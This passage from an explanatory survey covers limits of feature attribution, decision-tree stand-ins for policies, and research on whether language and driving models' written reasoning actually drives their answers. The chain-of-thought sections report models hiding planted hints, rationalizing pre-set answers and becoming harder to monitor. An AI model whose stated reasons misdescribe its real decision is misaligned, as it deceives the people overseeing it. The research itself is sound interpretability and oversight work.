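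They also tried versions of the game with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states. Training converged reliably, but they could not check whether the shares were right. A low training error there means only that the second network agrees with the first one's estimates, which may be wrong.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee by computing provable bounds on a neural network's exact Shapley values. It uses independent filling-in and calls the definition of v a central question for the whole approach. Computing the values exactly would not settle that question.

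### No better than a coin flip

Engineers often use attributions to predict what a model would do if one of its inputs changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large class of methods cannot do this reliably. The class includes SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one.

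These methods are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution its own function would give it.

Suppose an engineer wants to use the attribution for speed to tell whether the car would brake harder or more gently if it were going slightly faster. Call the engineer's worst-case chance of recognising a policy that brakes harder the sensitivity, and the worst-case chance of recognising one that brakes more gently the specificity. The theorem states that, for any rule based on the attribution alone,

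sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1 without looking at the policy at all.

The reason is easiest to see if speed is the only input. Completeness then fixes its attribution at the present braking force minus the average braking force. If these are 0.5 and 0.3, the attribution is 0.2. But a policy can have these two numbers whether it brakes harder or more gently at slightly higher speeds, as long as its braking at other speeds brings the average to 0.3. Linearity extends the argument to policies with many inputs, because a policy may depend on just one of them.

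The proof makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values further away. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for inputs with more than a few distinct values. It doesn't cover the toy policies, because a pedestrian is either present or absent. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the present input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

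This is a worst-case result, and training might in practice produce networks for which attributions work well. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, but not on any control policies. They changed one input at a time and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat chance on images. The image test was hard because it measured the effects of single pixels, while people usually read attributions by region.

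*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When inputs are strongly correlated, no method can rank all of them in a way that is both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. If pedestrians and brake lights nearly always appear together, one training run may produce a network that relies on pedestrians, and another may produce one that relies on brake lights. A faithful ranking must then differ between the two networks. This matters to someone who wants to know which input is important in general, but it doesn't prevent anyone from explaining what one particular car did.

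Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply in several cases. If the model is linear, all the usual methods give the right answer, and for very small changes the gradient does too. But a correct gradient can still be useless, like the zero gradient for the Atari joystick. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses gradients of functions that change in steps to show that an explanation can be non-trivial and still uninformative. It also points out that a perfectly faithful explanation may contain nothing beyond the output itself, such as "the car braked because its policy chose braking".

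The most general solution is to choose a precise question and run the model on many altered inputs. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether a model's output changes by more than 1% when ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark, change by up to 5%. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs will detect such a change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Replaying the braking scene without the child takes far fewer runs, because it tests only one particular change.

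### Readable stand-ins

Another approach is to replace the network with something people can read. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the obstacle less than 12 metres away?", that ends in an action. Saulières counts 34 works that explain an agent through a readable substitute for its policy, and half of them use decision trees.

An influential early method was VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed to make policies easier to verify. It works as follows:

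1. Let the trained network act, and record each state together with the action the network chose.
2. Fit a decision tree to a sample of these records, favouring states where a bad action would be costly.
3. Let the tree act, and record what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the old ones, fit a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

For the video game Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. But the network takes images as input, while the tree takes seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity. If the tree moves the paddle up because the ball is rising quickly, that accurately explains the tree's move, but it may not explain the network's, because the network may never compute the ball's velocity.

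Equal scores don't guarantee equal behaviour. Bastani and colleagues also extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and both the tree and the network played perfectly in testing. A verification program then found that the tree's paddle, unlike the network's, could swing back and forth and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen.

VIPER also gives little weight to disagreements that don't reduce the reward. It samples each state in proportion to the gap in expected reward between the best and worst actions. At the first junction in the road-sign example, both turns are worth 8 points, so the gap is zero and VIPER would leave the junction out. The tree might then turn left where the network turns right. Leaving the junction out is sensible for collecting points, but not for explaining why the network turned right.

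Even if the tree and the network choose the same action in every recorded scene, they may respond to different things, like the two policies that agreed throughout a test drive. The tree might test for brake lights while the network responds only to pedestrians.

Later work has tried to improve such trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distils a network into a tree, then cuts branches to make it easier to read. Pruning does not show that the network works in the same way as the tree.

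### Using the readable policy itself

If the tree itself drives the car, it doesn't have to match a network. Bastani and colleagues could repair their Pong tree by adding one test at the top, and then prove that the repaired tree never loses. Because the proof is about the tree, it holds for any system that uses the tree to act, as long as the game follows the rules the proof assumes.

Some researchers skip the network and train a readable policy from the start. Saulières counts 54 works on policies that are understandable by design, including trees, logical rules, equations and short programs. Trees are hard to train this way because their outputs change in jumps, so ordinary gradient methods don't apply directly. *SPOT* (2025) optimises tree policies directly and notes that a person can follow a small tree by hand. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) adapts gradient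 training to trees, so no information is lost by converting a finished policy into another form.

An engineer can explain a deployed tree's fast decision exactly by listing the tests that led to it, but that list may not show how much of the decision is owed to each input. The earlier policy, which brakes for a pedestrian or brake lights, could be written as two different trees. One tests for a pedestrian first, the other tests for lights first, and each runs its second test only if the first finds nothing. The two trees always choose the same action, so their Shapley values are identical, at 0.405 for each input. But when both causes are present, the first tree brakes after checking only for a pedestrian, and the second after checking only for lights. The first tree's computation then uses only the pedestrian, even though the car would have braked without one.

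Trees also become harder to understand as they grow. For a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, and it still scored slightly below the network (4,014 versus 4,189). An engineer could trace any single decision through a tree that size but would struggle to understand the whole policy.

A car's decision tree would also need inputs such as "pedestrian ahead", which another neural network usually produces from camera images. If that network mistakes glare for a pedestrian, the tree accurately explains why the car braked after receiving the label "pedestrian", but doesn't explain how the network arrived at that label.

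## When a language model writes out its reasons, do they decide the answer?

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text may not cause the answer, though it looks like the cause because it comes first. The forward pass that processes the question may already determine the answer, and the model may then write text that leads up to it. In that case, the chain of thought would be a rationalization of a fast decision.

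Each forward pass of a language model takes in the question and everything the model has written so far, so the pass that produces the answer can use the written reasons or bypass them. Researchers have to intervene to find out which it does.

### Planted hints

The best-known test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". Suppose a model answers 100 questions with and without such a hint, and the hint changes 20 of its answers to the suggested option. If the model's written reasoning mentions the hint's influence in 5 of those 20 cases, the model scores 25%. The other 80 questions don't count, because the hint didn't change the answer.

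Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position without ever mentioning it in their reasoning, and that this cut their accuracy by as much as 36%. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

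Researchers can sometimes see how a hint affected a model's answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced the intermediate value 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted them better than size did. Scores also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5% of effective hints that made an option look like their own earlier answer. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2%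 of helpful ones.

It is hard to know how much to trust the exact percentages, because they depend on the scoring method and on which text is scored. When Young judged the same 10,276 hint-influenced answers by three methods, the scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the answers would miss most of them.

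A high score shows that a model's text tends to disclose one planted cause. The rest of the text could still be irrelevant to the answer.

### Asking the question both ways round

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. The researchers put questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" to 15 leading models and one baseline model.

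Suppose the right answers are yes to one question and no to its reverse, and the model answers each ten times. If it says yes nine times to the first and seven times to the reverse, 16 of its 20 answers are yes. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same and the model leaned the same way on similar questions. The test would not flag a model that had the facts backwards, because its answers, no to the first question and yes to the reverse, would be wrong but consistent with each other.

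In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, with the written reasoning that the places are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, with the written reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

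The test flagged 13.49% of the 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. All three models date from 2025 or earlier. Raising Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) slightly increased its rate, because it sometimes invented grounds for an answer where it had previously declined to give one.

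Arcuschin and colleagues admit that they have not established causation. Rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, such as a film's release date, and those facts might then decide the answer. In that case the written reasons would decide the answer, as they appear to, but the facts in them would be unreliable. They think rationalization is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of the bias towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

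A rate near zero also doesn't show that the text decides the answers. A model would have a rate near zero if it got both questions right in one forward pass and then wrote sensible geographical reasons.

### Cutting the text short

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer at once. Suppose the model answers 100 four-option questions, writing ten sentences of reasoning for each. If its answer after two sentences matches its final answer on 95 questions, the last eight sentences made little difference. If it matches on only 30, which is close to guessing, the model needed more of the text.

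Lanham and colleagues add that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer may still be faithful, like any post-hoc explanation. But such reasoning did not help produce the answer, so nothing guarantees that it is accurate.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined this test with two others on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the written reasoning, they forced an early answer, used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations, and asked another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the start. The model reading the text could not name the answer until much later.

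The mismatch was measured as how much faster the reader's accuracy rose than the probe's. If the probe stays at 90% throughout while the reader climbs from 50% to 90%, the difference is roughly 0.4. If both climb at the same rate, it is 0. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU but 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-OSS differed less between the two benchmarks, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

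The same model can write reasoning that helps decide its answer to one question and reasoning that has no effect on its answer to another. Size also matters, since a large model may quickly decide a question that a small one has to work through. On MMLU, the probe was accurate early in the full DeepSeek-R1's text, but on a small version with 1.5 billion parameters it started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

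These averages don't show how the answer develops within a single text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer and found that it rose steadily on average, but that in any individual text most of the rise came in one jump. This suggests that a few sentences, or perhaps just one, often determine the answer.

### Answers that exist before the reasons

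If a model has settled on an answer before it writes anything, its activations at that moment should reveal the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning starts. Then they took the average for questions that ended in yes and subtracted the average for questions that ended in no:

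w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. The probe predicts the answer to a new question from how closely the model's activations on that question point in this direction. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe before reasoning |
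|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether sports sentences are plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted the answer best on tasks where reasoning helped least. It did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, and its AUC on that task was only 0.69 to 0.78 for the other four models.

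A probe can predict an answer that isn't yet settled, though. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, 52% of Gemma 2 9B's correct answers to the sports questions flipped, even though the probe had an AUC of 0.956 on this task. The activations may have contained a leaning that the written reasoning then confirmed or reversed. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, however, at most 20% of the answers flipped, so most of those answers didn't depend on the written reasoning.

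Replacing the reasoning with a misleading argument had a larger effect. On the anachronism questions, it changed more than half of every model's answers. So a model may not need the written reasoning but still follow it when someone else supplies it.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of w to their activations, which often flipped the answer. Equally large changes in unrelated directions flipped fewer answers. Some of the steered models wrote true statements and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, so the answer must have come from somewhere other than the text. Others wrote a false statement that fit the answer, such as one that wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave the wrong answer.

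The Messi case doesn't show that the answer was fixed before the model wrote its reasons, because the researchers steered the model at every step after the prompt, including while it was writing. The steering may have produced the false sentence, which may then have produced the answer. To show that the answer was fixed beforehand, they would have to steer only before the writing starts and then check whether the text still affects the answer.

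Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar pattern in how models choose whether to call an outside tool. A probe could predict this choice very reliably from activations before the model acted, and in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and the test. When a choice flipped, the model often justified the new one in its text instead of resisting it.

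Probes can also help detect whether a hint changed the answer. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested this on cases where the text never mentions the hint. A probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model, did after reading the whole text. A probe applied after the reasoning did better. GPT-5 nano is a weak reader, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

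They also trained a probe to tell which option the hint had suggested. It succeeded at the start of the text, but its accuracy fell to near chance in the middle and recovered towards the end. In two of the three models, it worked well at the end even when the final answer went against the hint, so the hint was present in the activations whether or not it influenced the answer.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show how easily a probe can mislead in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They fed a model its own analyses of computer code and trained probes to detect which reasoning steps each analysis contained. The probes reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.98, but simple classifiers given only the text did about equally well, so the probes may just have detected what the model was reading. Removing one of the probe's directions from the activations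 changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11. This is weak evidence that the direction matters.

### Changing the reasons

Researchers can also alter one step and leave the rest of the text in place. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) makes small random changes to the numbers in a step and calls the step decorative if this barely affects the answer.

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on three-digit addition. To add 111 and 435, the model GPT-OSS-20B writes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The researchers changed the second 511 to 611. The model should continue with 641 if it relies on the edited text, or 541 if it gets the number elsewhere. Across all edited steps, it followed the edit only 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half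 the time and gave the original one otherwise.

Kang and colleagues take this to mean that the model had often worked out the answer independently of the text. But each edit changes only one number, so the model might have recomputed the sum from the unchanged question and other steps.

When the model continued writing after an edit introduced a mistake, it explicitly corrected the mistake in 73.3% of a sample of 60 texts. In 13.3%, it reasoned with the wrong number but still gave the right answer. In another 10%, it added an unnecessary step that turned the error into part of a correct calculation, such as "252 + 500 − 325" for 252 + 175.

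These corrections are a problem for the whole method, because the model may normally rely on the 511 it has written and stop relying on it only when the number looks wrong. Every edit would then make the text seem less important than it usually is. To check, Kang and colleagues made their change inside the network instead of in the text. Changes in the middle layers usually carried through to the result, but changes in the earliest and latest layers mostly didn't, as if the early layers were filtering out numbers that don't fit. When they also forced the model to keep the attention pattern it uses on unedited sums, it followed the edited number more often, so the edit had changed the dependence the experiment was supposed to measure.

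In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted whole thoughts into the reasoning of three models. This reliably changed the answers, so the text can influence what a model does. A model's own text may usually have less influence, because an inserted thought adds something new, while the model's own sentences may only repeat what its activations already contain. When asked to explain their changed answers, the models didn't mention the most extreme inserted hints over 90% of the time and gave unrelated reasons instead.

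### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is not a sufficient explanation unless someone has checked it against what the model did. They argue that a network computes along many routes at once, but a text can present only one. Asked for the square root of 144, a model may recall the answer, calculate it and match it to similar problems, all in the same pass. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its text then leaves the answer unchanged, because another route supplies the 12. This account is plausible, although Kang and colleagues' results suggest that deleting a step may itself cause the model to use another route.

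They also worry about how people use these texts. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text is faithful. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 out of 37 do.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to how much of this case rests on hints. Any short text must leave things out, they argue, so a text that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. If so, the model should mention the hint in some of its texts when it answers the same question repeatedly. Suppose it follows the hint in n attempts and mentions it in c of them. The chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one mention is

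faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 20 attempts and 2 mentions, this is 10% for one attempt, 45% for five and 97% for sixteen.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the measured figure reached nearly 90% at sixteen attempts for the small model Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for two other models. When the hint was a hidden label or a visual mark, extra attempts hardly helped any of them. As the example shows, the measure can approach 100% even if nine texts out of ten leave the hint out, so someone who reads only one text is still likely to be misled about what mattered.

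Zaman and Srivastava's stronger argument is that a hint can influence the answer through the text even if the text never mentions the hint. For example, a model might choose option C 10% of the time without a hint and 70% of the time with one. If it chooses C 40% of the time when the hint is removed but the reasoning written under its influence is kept, then 30 of the 60 percentage points came through the text. Zaman and Srivastava found effects of this kind in texts that never mention the hint. Replacing such texts with three dots changed over 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one.

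That is good evidence that these reasons help to decide the answer, but they are not a full explanation, because the text still leaves out why the model looked for reasons to choose C. Barez and colleagues define an explanation that omits a critical cause as unfaithful, however much the text contributed to the answer. They accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but still consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. I think they are right when someone wants to know why a model acted. Such a text can accurately be described as "part of what led to the answer".

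### When the model needs the text

Some researchers reply that the problem should disappear for hard tasks. If a task takes more steps than a model can carry out in one forward pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept this for some complex tasks, and the results on GPQA-Diamond and logical deduction support it.

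But written reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer can still hide a cause of that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* examined how a patient's details affected a model's answer. When the written reasoning was held fixed, changing the patient's sex had only about 8% of its total effect, so most of the effect seems to have passed through the text. This could happen without the text mentioning sex, for instance if the model emphasized different symptoms for men and women.

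Readers may also fail to use what a text contains. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three language models the computer code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and asked whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one model's analyses, the panel was right 42% of the time, but it would have been right 53% of the time if it had called every analysis correct. This problem is separate from faithfulness, since even a faithful text would not help a reader who can't judge it.

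The argument from difficulty also covers fewer tasks as models improve. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the range of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". OpenAI also reported a substantial decrease in how well the model's reasoning text reveals its behaviour. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though its text remains legible and informative.

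*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without writing out any reasoning first, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 to 40 minutes. The plausible range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because existing tests contain too few long tasks. According to press reports that OpenAI has not fully confirmed, the model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, which would let it do more computation before it writes anything.

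A model that can do half an hour's work without writing out its reasoning can also answer most exam questions that way. If it writes reasons for such an answer, we can't assume that it needed them. We also can't assume that a driving model needed to write "pedestrian ahead" before braking, since other driving policies brake well in a single forward pass.

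## Do cars and robots that state their reasons act on them?

When a driving model writes "pedestrian ahead" and then brakes, it may have braked because of that sentence, or it may have braked because of the camera images and written a sentence that happens to fit. Several research groups tested this in 2026 by changing the text, the images or the training. Their results differ sharply, sometimes for the same model.

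### How text reaches the trajectory

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe driving with written reasoning in two steps:

c ~ p(c | x)

a ~ p(a | c, x)

Here x is the situation, including the camera frames, the car's recent motion and any instructions. The model first writes the text c, then produces the trajectory a, a list of positions the car should pass through. Because the model also receives x in the second step, the trajectory can depend directly on the images instead of on the text.

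A system's design determines how much its written reasoning can influence its driving. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues with codes for short movements, so its own text is part of the input when it chooses each movement. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 write a single sentence, and a separate component then generates the path from the language model's internal results. ORION passes its planner a list of numbers from the language model instead of the words. OmniDrive's planner doesn't use the written reasoning, so editing it could not change the path.

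Designers can't simply withhold the images from the planner, because "Slow down for the cyclist" doesn't specify how far away the cyclist is or how the road bends, and the car needs both details to follow a safe path. But if the planner can find the cyclist in the images, it may not need the sentence to decide to slow down.

Manalu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without certain kinds of information. The models could still plan well without writing any reasoning, so Song and colleagues proposed that the reasoning is only a by-product. But a model that has learned to write reasons may still use them, even if another model can learn to drive without them. To test this, researchers have to edit the reasoning that one trained model writes and leave everything else the same.

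### Editing a car's reasons

Manalu and colleagues did this with AutoVLA, ORION and the two Alpamayo models. They changed each model's own reasoning in five ways:

- They deleted it.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.
- They had a language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
- They negated the decision with a fixed template, for example by replacing a plan to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path is clear.
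- They swapped in a decision from another scene.

Any change of wording might move the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. The effect of an edit is

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

where D is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. If rewriting the decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect is 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far that moved the path. The table gives the results in metres for two sets of recorded driving scenes, DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV.

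| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | Swapped | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
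| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION changed their paths more when their reasoning text was deleted or replaced with filler than when its meaning was changed. Averaged over the two models, deletion and filler moved the path 15.65% as far as blanking the cameras did, and the three changes of meaning moved it 3.26% as far. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. These models seem to need some text where their reasoning normally goes, but its content matters much less.

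Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence barely changed its path, but each of the three changes to the sentence's meaning had a clear effect. Rewriting the decision had the largest effect, 19.46% of that of blanking the cameras. Cox and colleagues found something similar in language models, which often kept their answers when their reasoning was removed but changed them when given a misleading argument.

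### Is 19% a small effect?

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, because it removes the road, the traffic and the signals all at once, and we shouldn't expect editing one sentence to have nearly as much effect. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did. That is more than half the width of a typical lane, and could be enough to make a car hit a parked truck it would otherwise have passed.

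A better benchmark would be how far the path would move if the model fully followed the new sentence. Nudging right instead of left may move the path only a metre or two, while stopping instead of driving on can shorten it by tens of metres.

The averages also don't show how often the model followed an edit. An average of 0.64 metres could mean that every path moved by about that much, or that one path in ten moved by 6.4 metres and the rest stayed the same. The averages also leave out direction, so a path that moved left after an edit to "nudge right" would still count as a response.

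A model may also ignore an edit only because it conflicts with the rest of the input, as in the experiments on written arithmetic. If researchers edit the reasoning to say that the path is clear, but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car shouldn't drive on. The small effects of these edits are therefore only weak evidence that the models ignore their unedited reasoning.

### Removing the object

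A car's statement that it is slowing for a truck may be correct even if the text had no effect on its path, because its planner may have responded to the truck in the images. Manalu and colleagues tested whether planners respond to such objects by editing them out of the images.

For each scene, they picked an object that the model had named in its reasoning, outlined it in every camera view and used an image-editing model to replace it with background. They chose an editor that also removes shadows, reflections and glare, which could otherwise reveal that the object had been there. As a result, the test can't distinguish a response to a truck from a response to its shadow. They edited out 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, then had each model write new reasoning and plan a new path.

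The new reasoning no longer cited the removed objects, so the stated reasons do depend on what the cameras show. But the path didn't always change when the reasoning did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. So at least one of the two explanations misdescribed the path, and the truck wasn't needed to produce that path. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

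### Left and right

They also ran a simpler check of whether a model's path goes left or right when the model writes that it will. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes (93%) from DriveLM and in 66 of 74 (89%) from PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 (46%), and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), about as often as a coin flip would.

Changing AutoVLA's stated decision barely moved the car's path, so its high score doesn't show that its text steers the car. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path that turns left.

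The Alpamayo models may have scored low partly because the researchers judged a path's direction by the side on which it ended. A car that nudges left around an obstacle may still end up on the right if the road bends right, or it may steer back before the path ends. Alpamayo 1.5's left and right paths ended a median of 0.01 metres apart, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA's on DriveLM. Many of AutoVLA's were therefore probably real turns, for which these problems hardly matter.

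A fairer test of nudges would measure how far each path strays from the centre of the lane along the way. Without one, 71 out of 155 is not good evidence that the model contradicts itself more than half the time.

### Two more tests of Alpamayo 1.5

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) took one recorded scene of a car accelerating straight through a green light and replaced the model's reasoning with five conflicting alternatives: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. A model that acts on its reasoning should produce five very different paths. With the camera images available, Alpamayo 1.5 and another driving model, OpenREAD, each produced nearly the same path every time.

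OpenREAD's paths began to differ when the researchers hid the images, and differed more when they also hid the car's recent motion. Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed the same under all conditions, and Chembu and colleagues infer that the part of the model that plots the path never reads the reasoning. Manalu and colleagues' results from 349 driving events show clear effects, which are hard to reconcile with this inference. The complete lack of effect could also mean that the inserted text never reached that part of the model in this experiment.

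*CausalDriveBench* mostly compares how well models answer questions about a scene with how well they plan a path through it. Across 13 models, the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.1). When the prompt described a change to the scene that called for different driving, ORION planned essentially the same path in 98.7% of cases, and another model, WiseAD, did so in about 17%. So a model saying it would stop at a red light is poor evidence that it would.

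Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found more of a connection between stated reasoning and driving by making the reasoning better instead of worse. They trained a second model to predict, while Alpamayo 1.5 is still writing a sentence, whether that sentence will be correct. When it predicts an error, the system steers the next words towards ones more likely to make the sentence correct. This raised the share of correct sentences from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. The driving model stayed the same, so any change in the driving had to come through the text.

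In 888 simulated drives, the car's greatest distance from the path of the original human-driven car fell by 5.9% on average. In the 300 hardest drives, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%, but the researchers had picked those drives because the original model strayed far from the recorded path, so any second attempt might do better on them. Over all 888 drives, the rate fell from 16.22% to 15.32%, which was not statistically significant. These percentages work out to a slight rise in collisions in the other 588 drives, from 98 to 104.

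The braking results are more direct evidence that the car acts on its text. In the hardest drives, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total slowing after such statements nearly tripled. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 was about to turn left and wrote that it would accelerate because the light for straight-ahead traffic was green. When the researchers replaced that statement with one about the yellow left-turn arrow, the planned path had the car slowing towards a stop.

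Unlike most of Manalu and colleagues' edits, these corrections agree with the images, so the model doesn't have to choose between the text and what the cameras show. Together, the two studies suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's text has some influence on its driving, and they are better evidence on this question than the single green light.

### A robot with the wrong instruction

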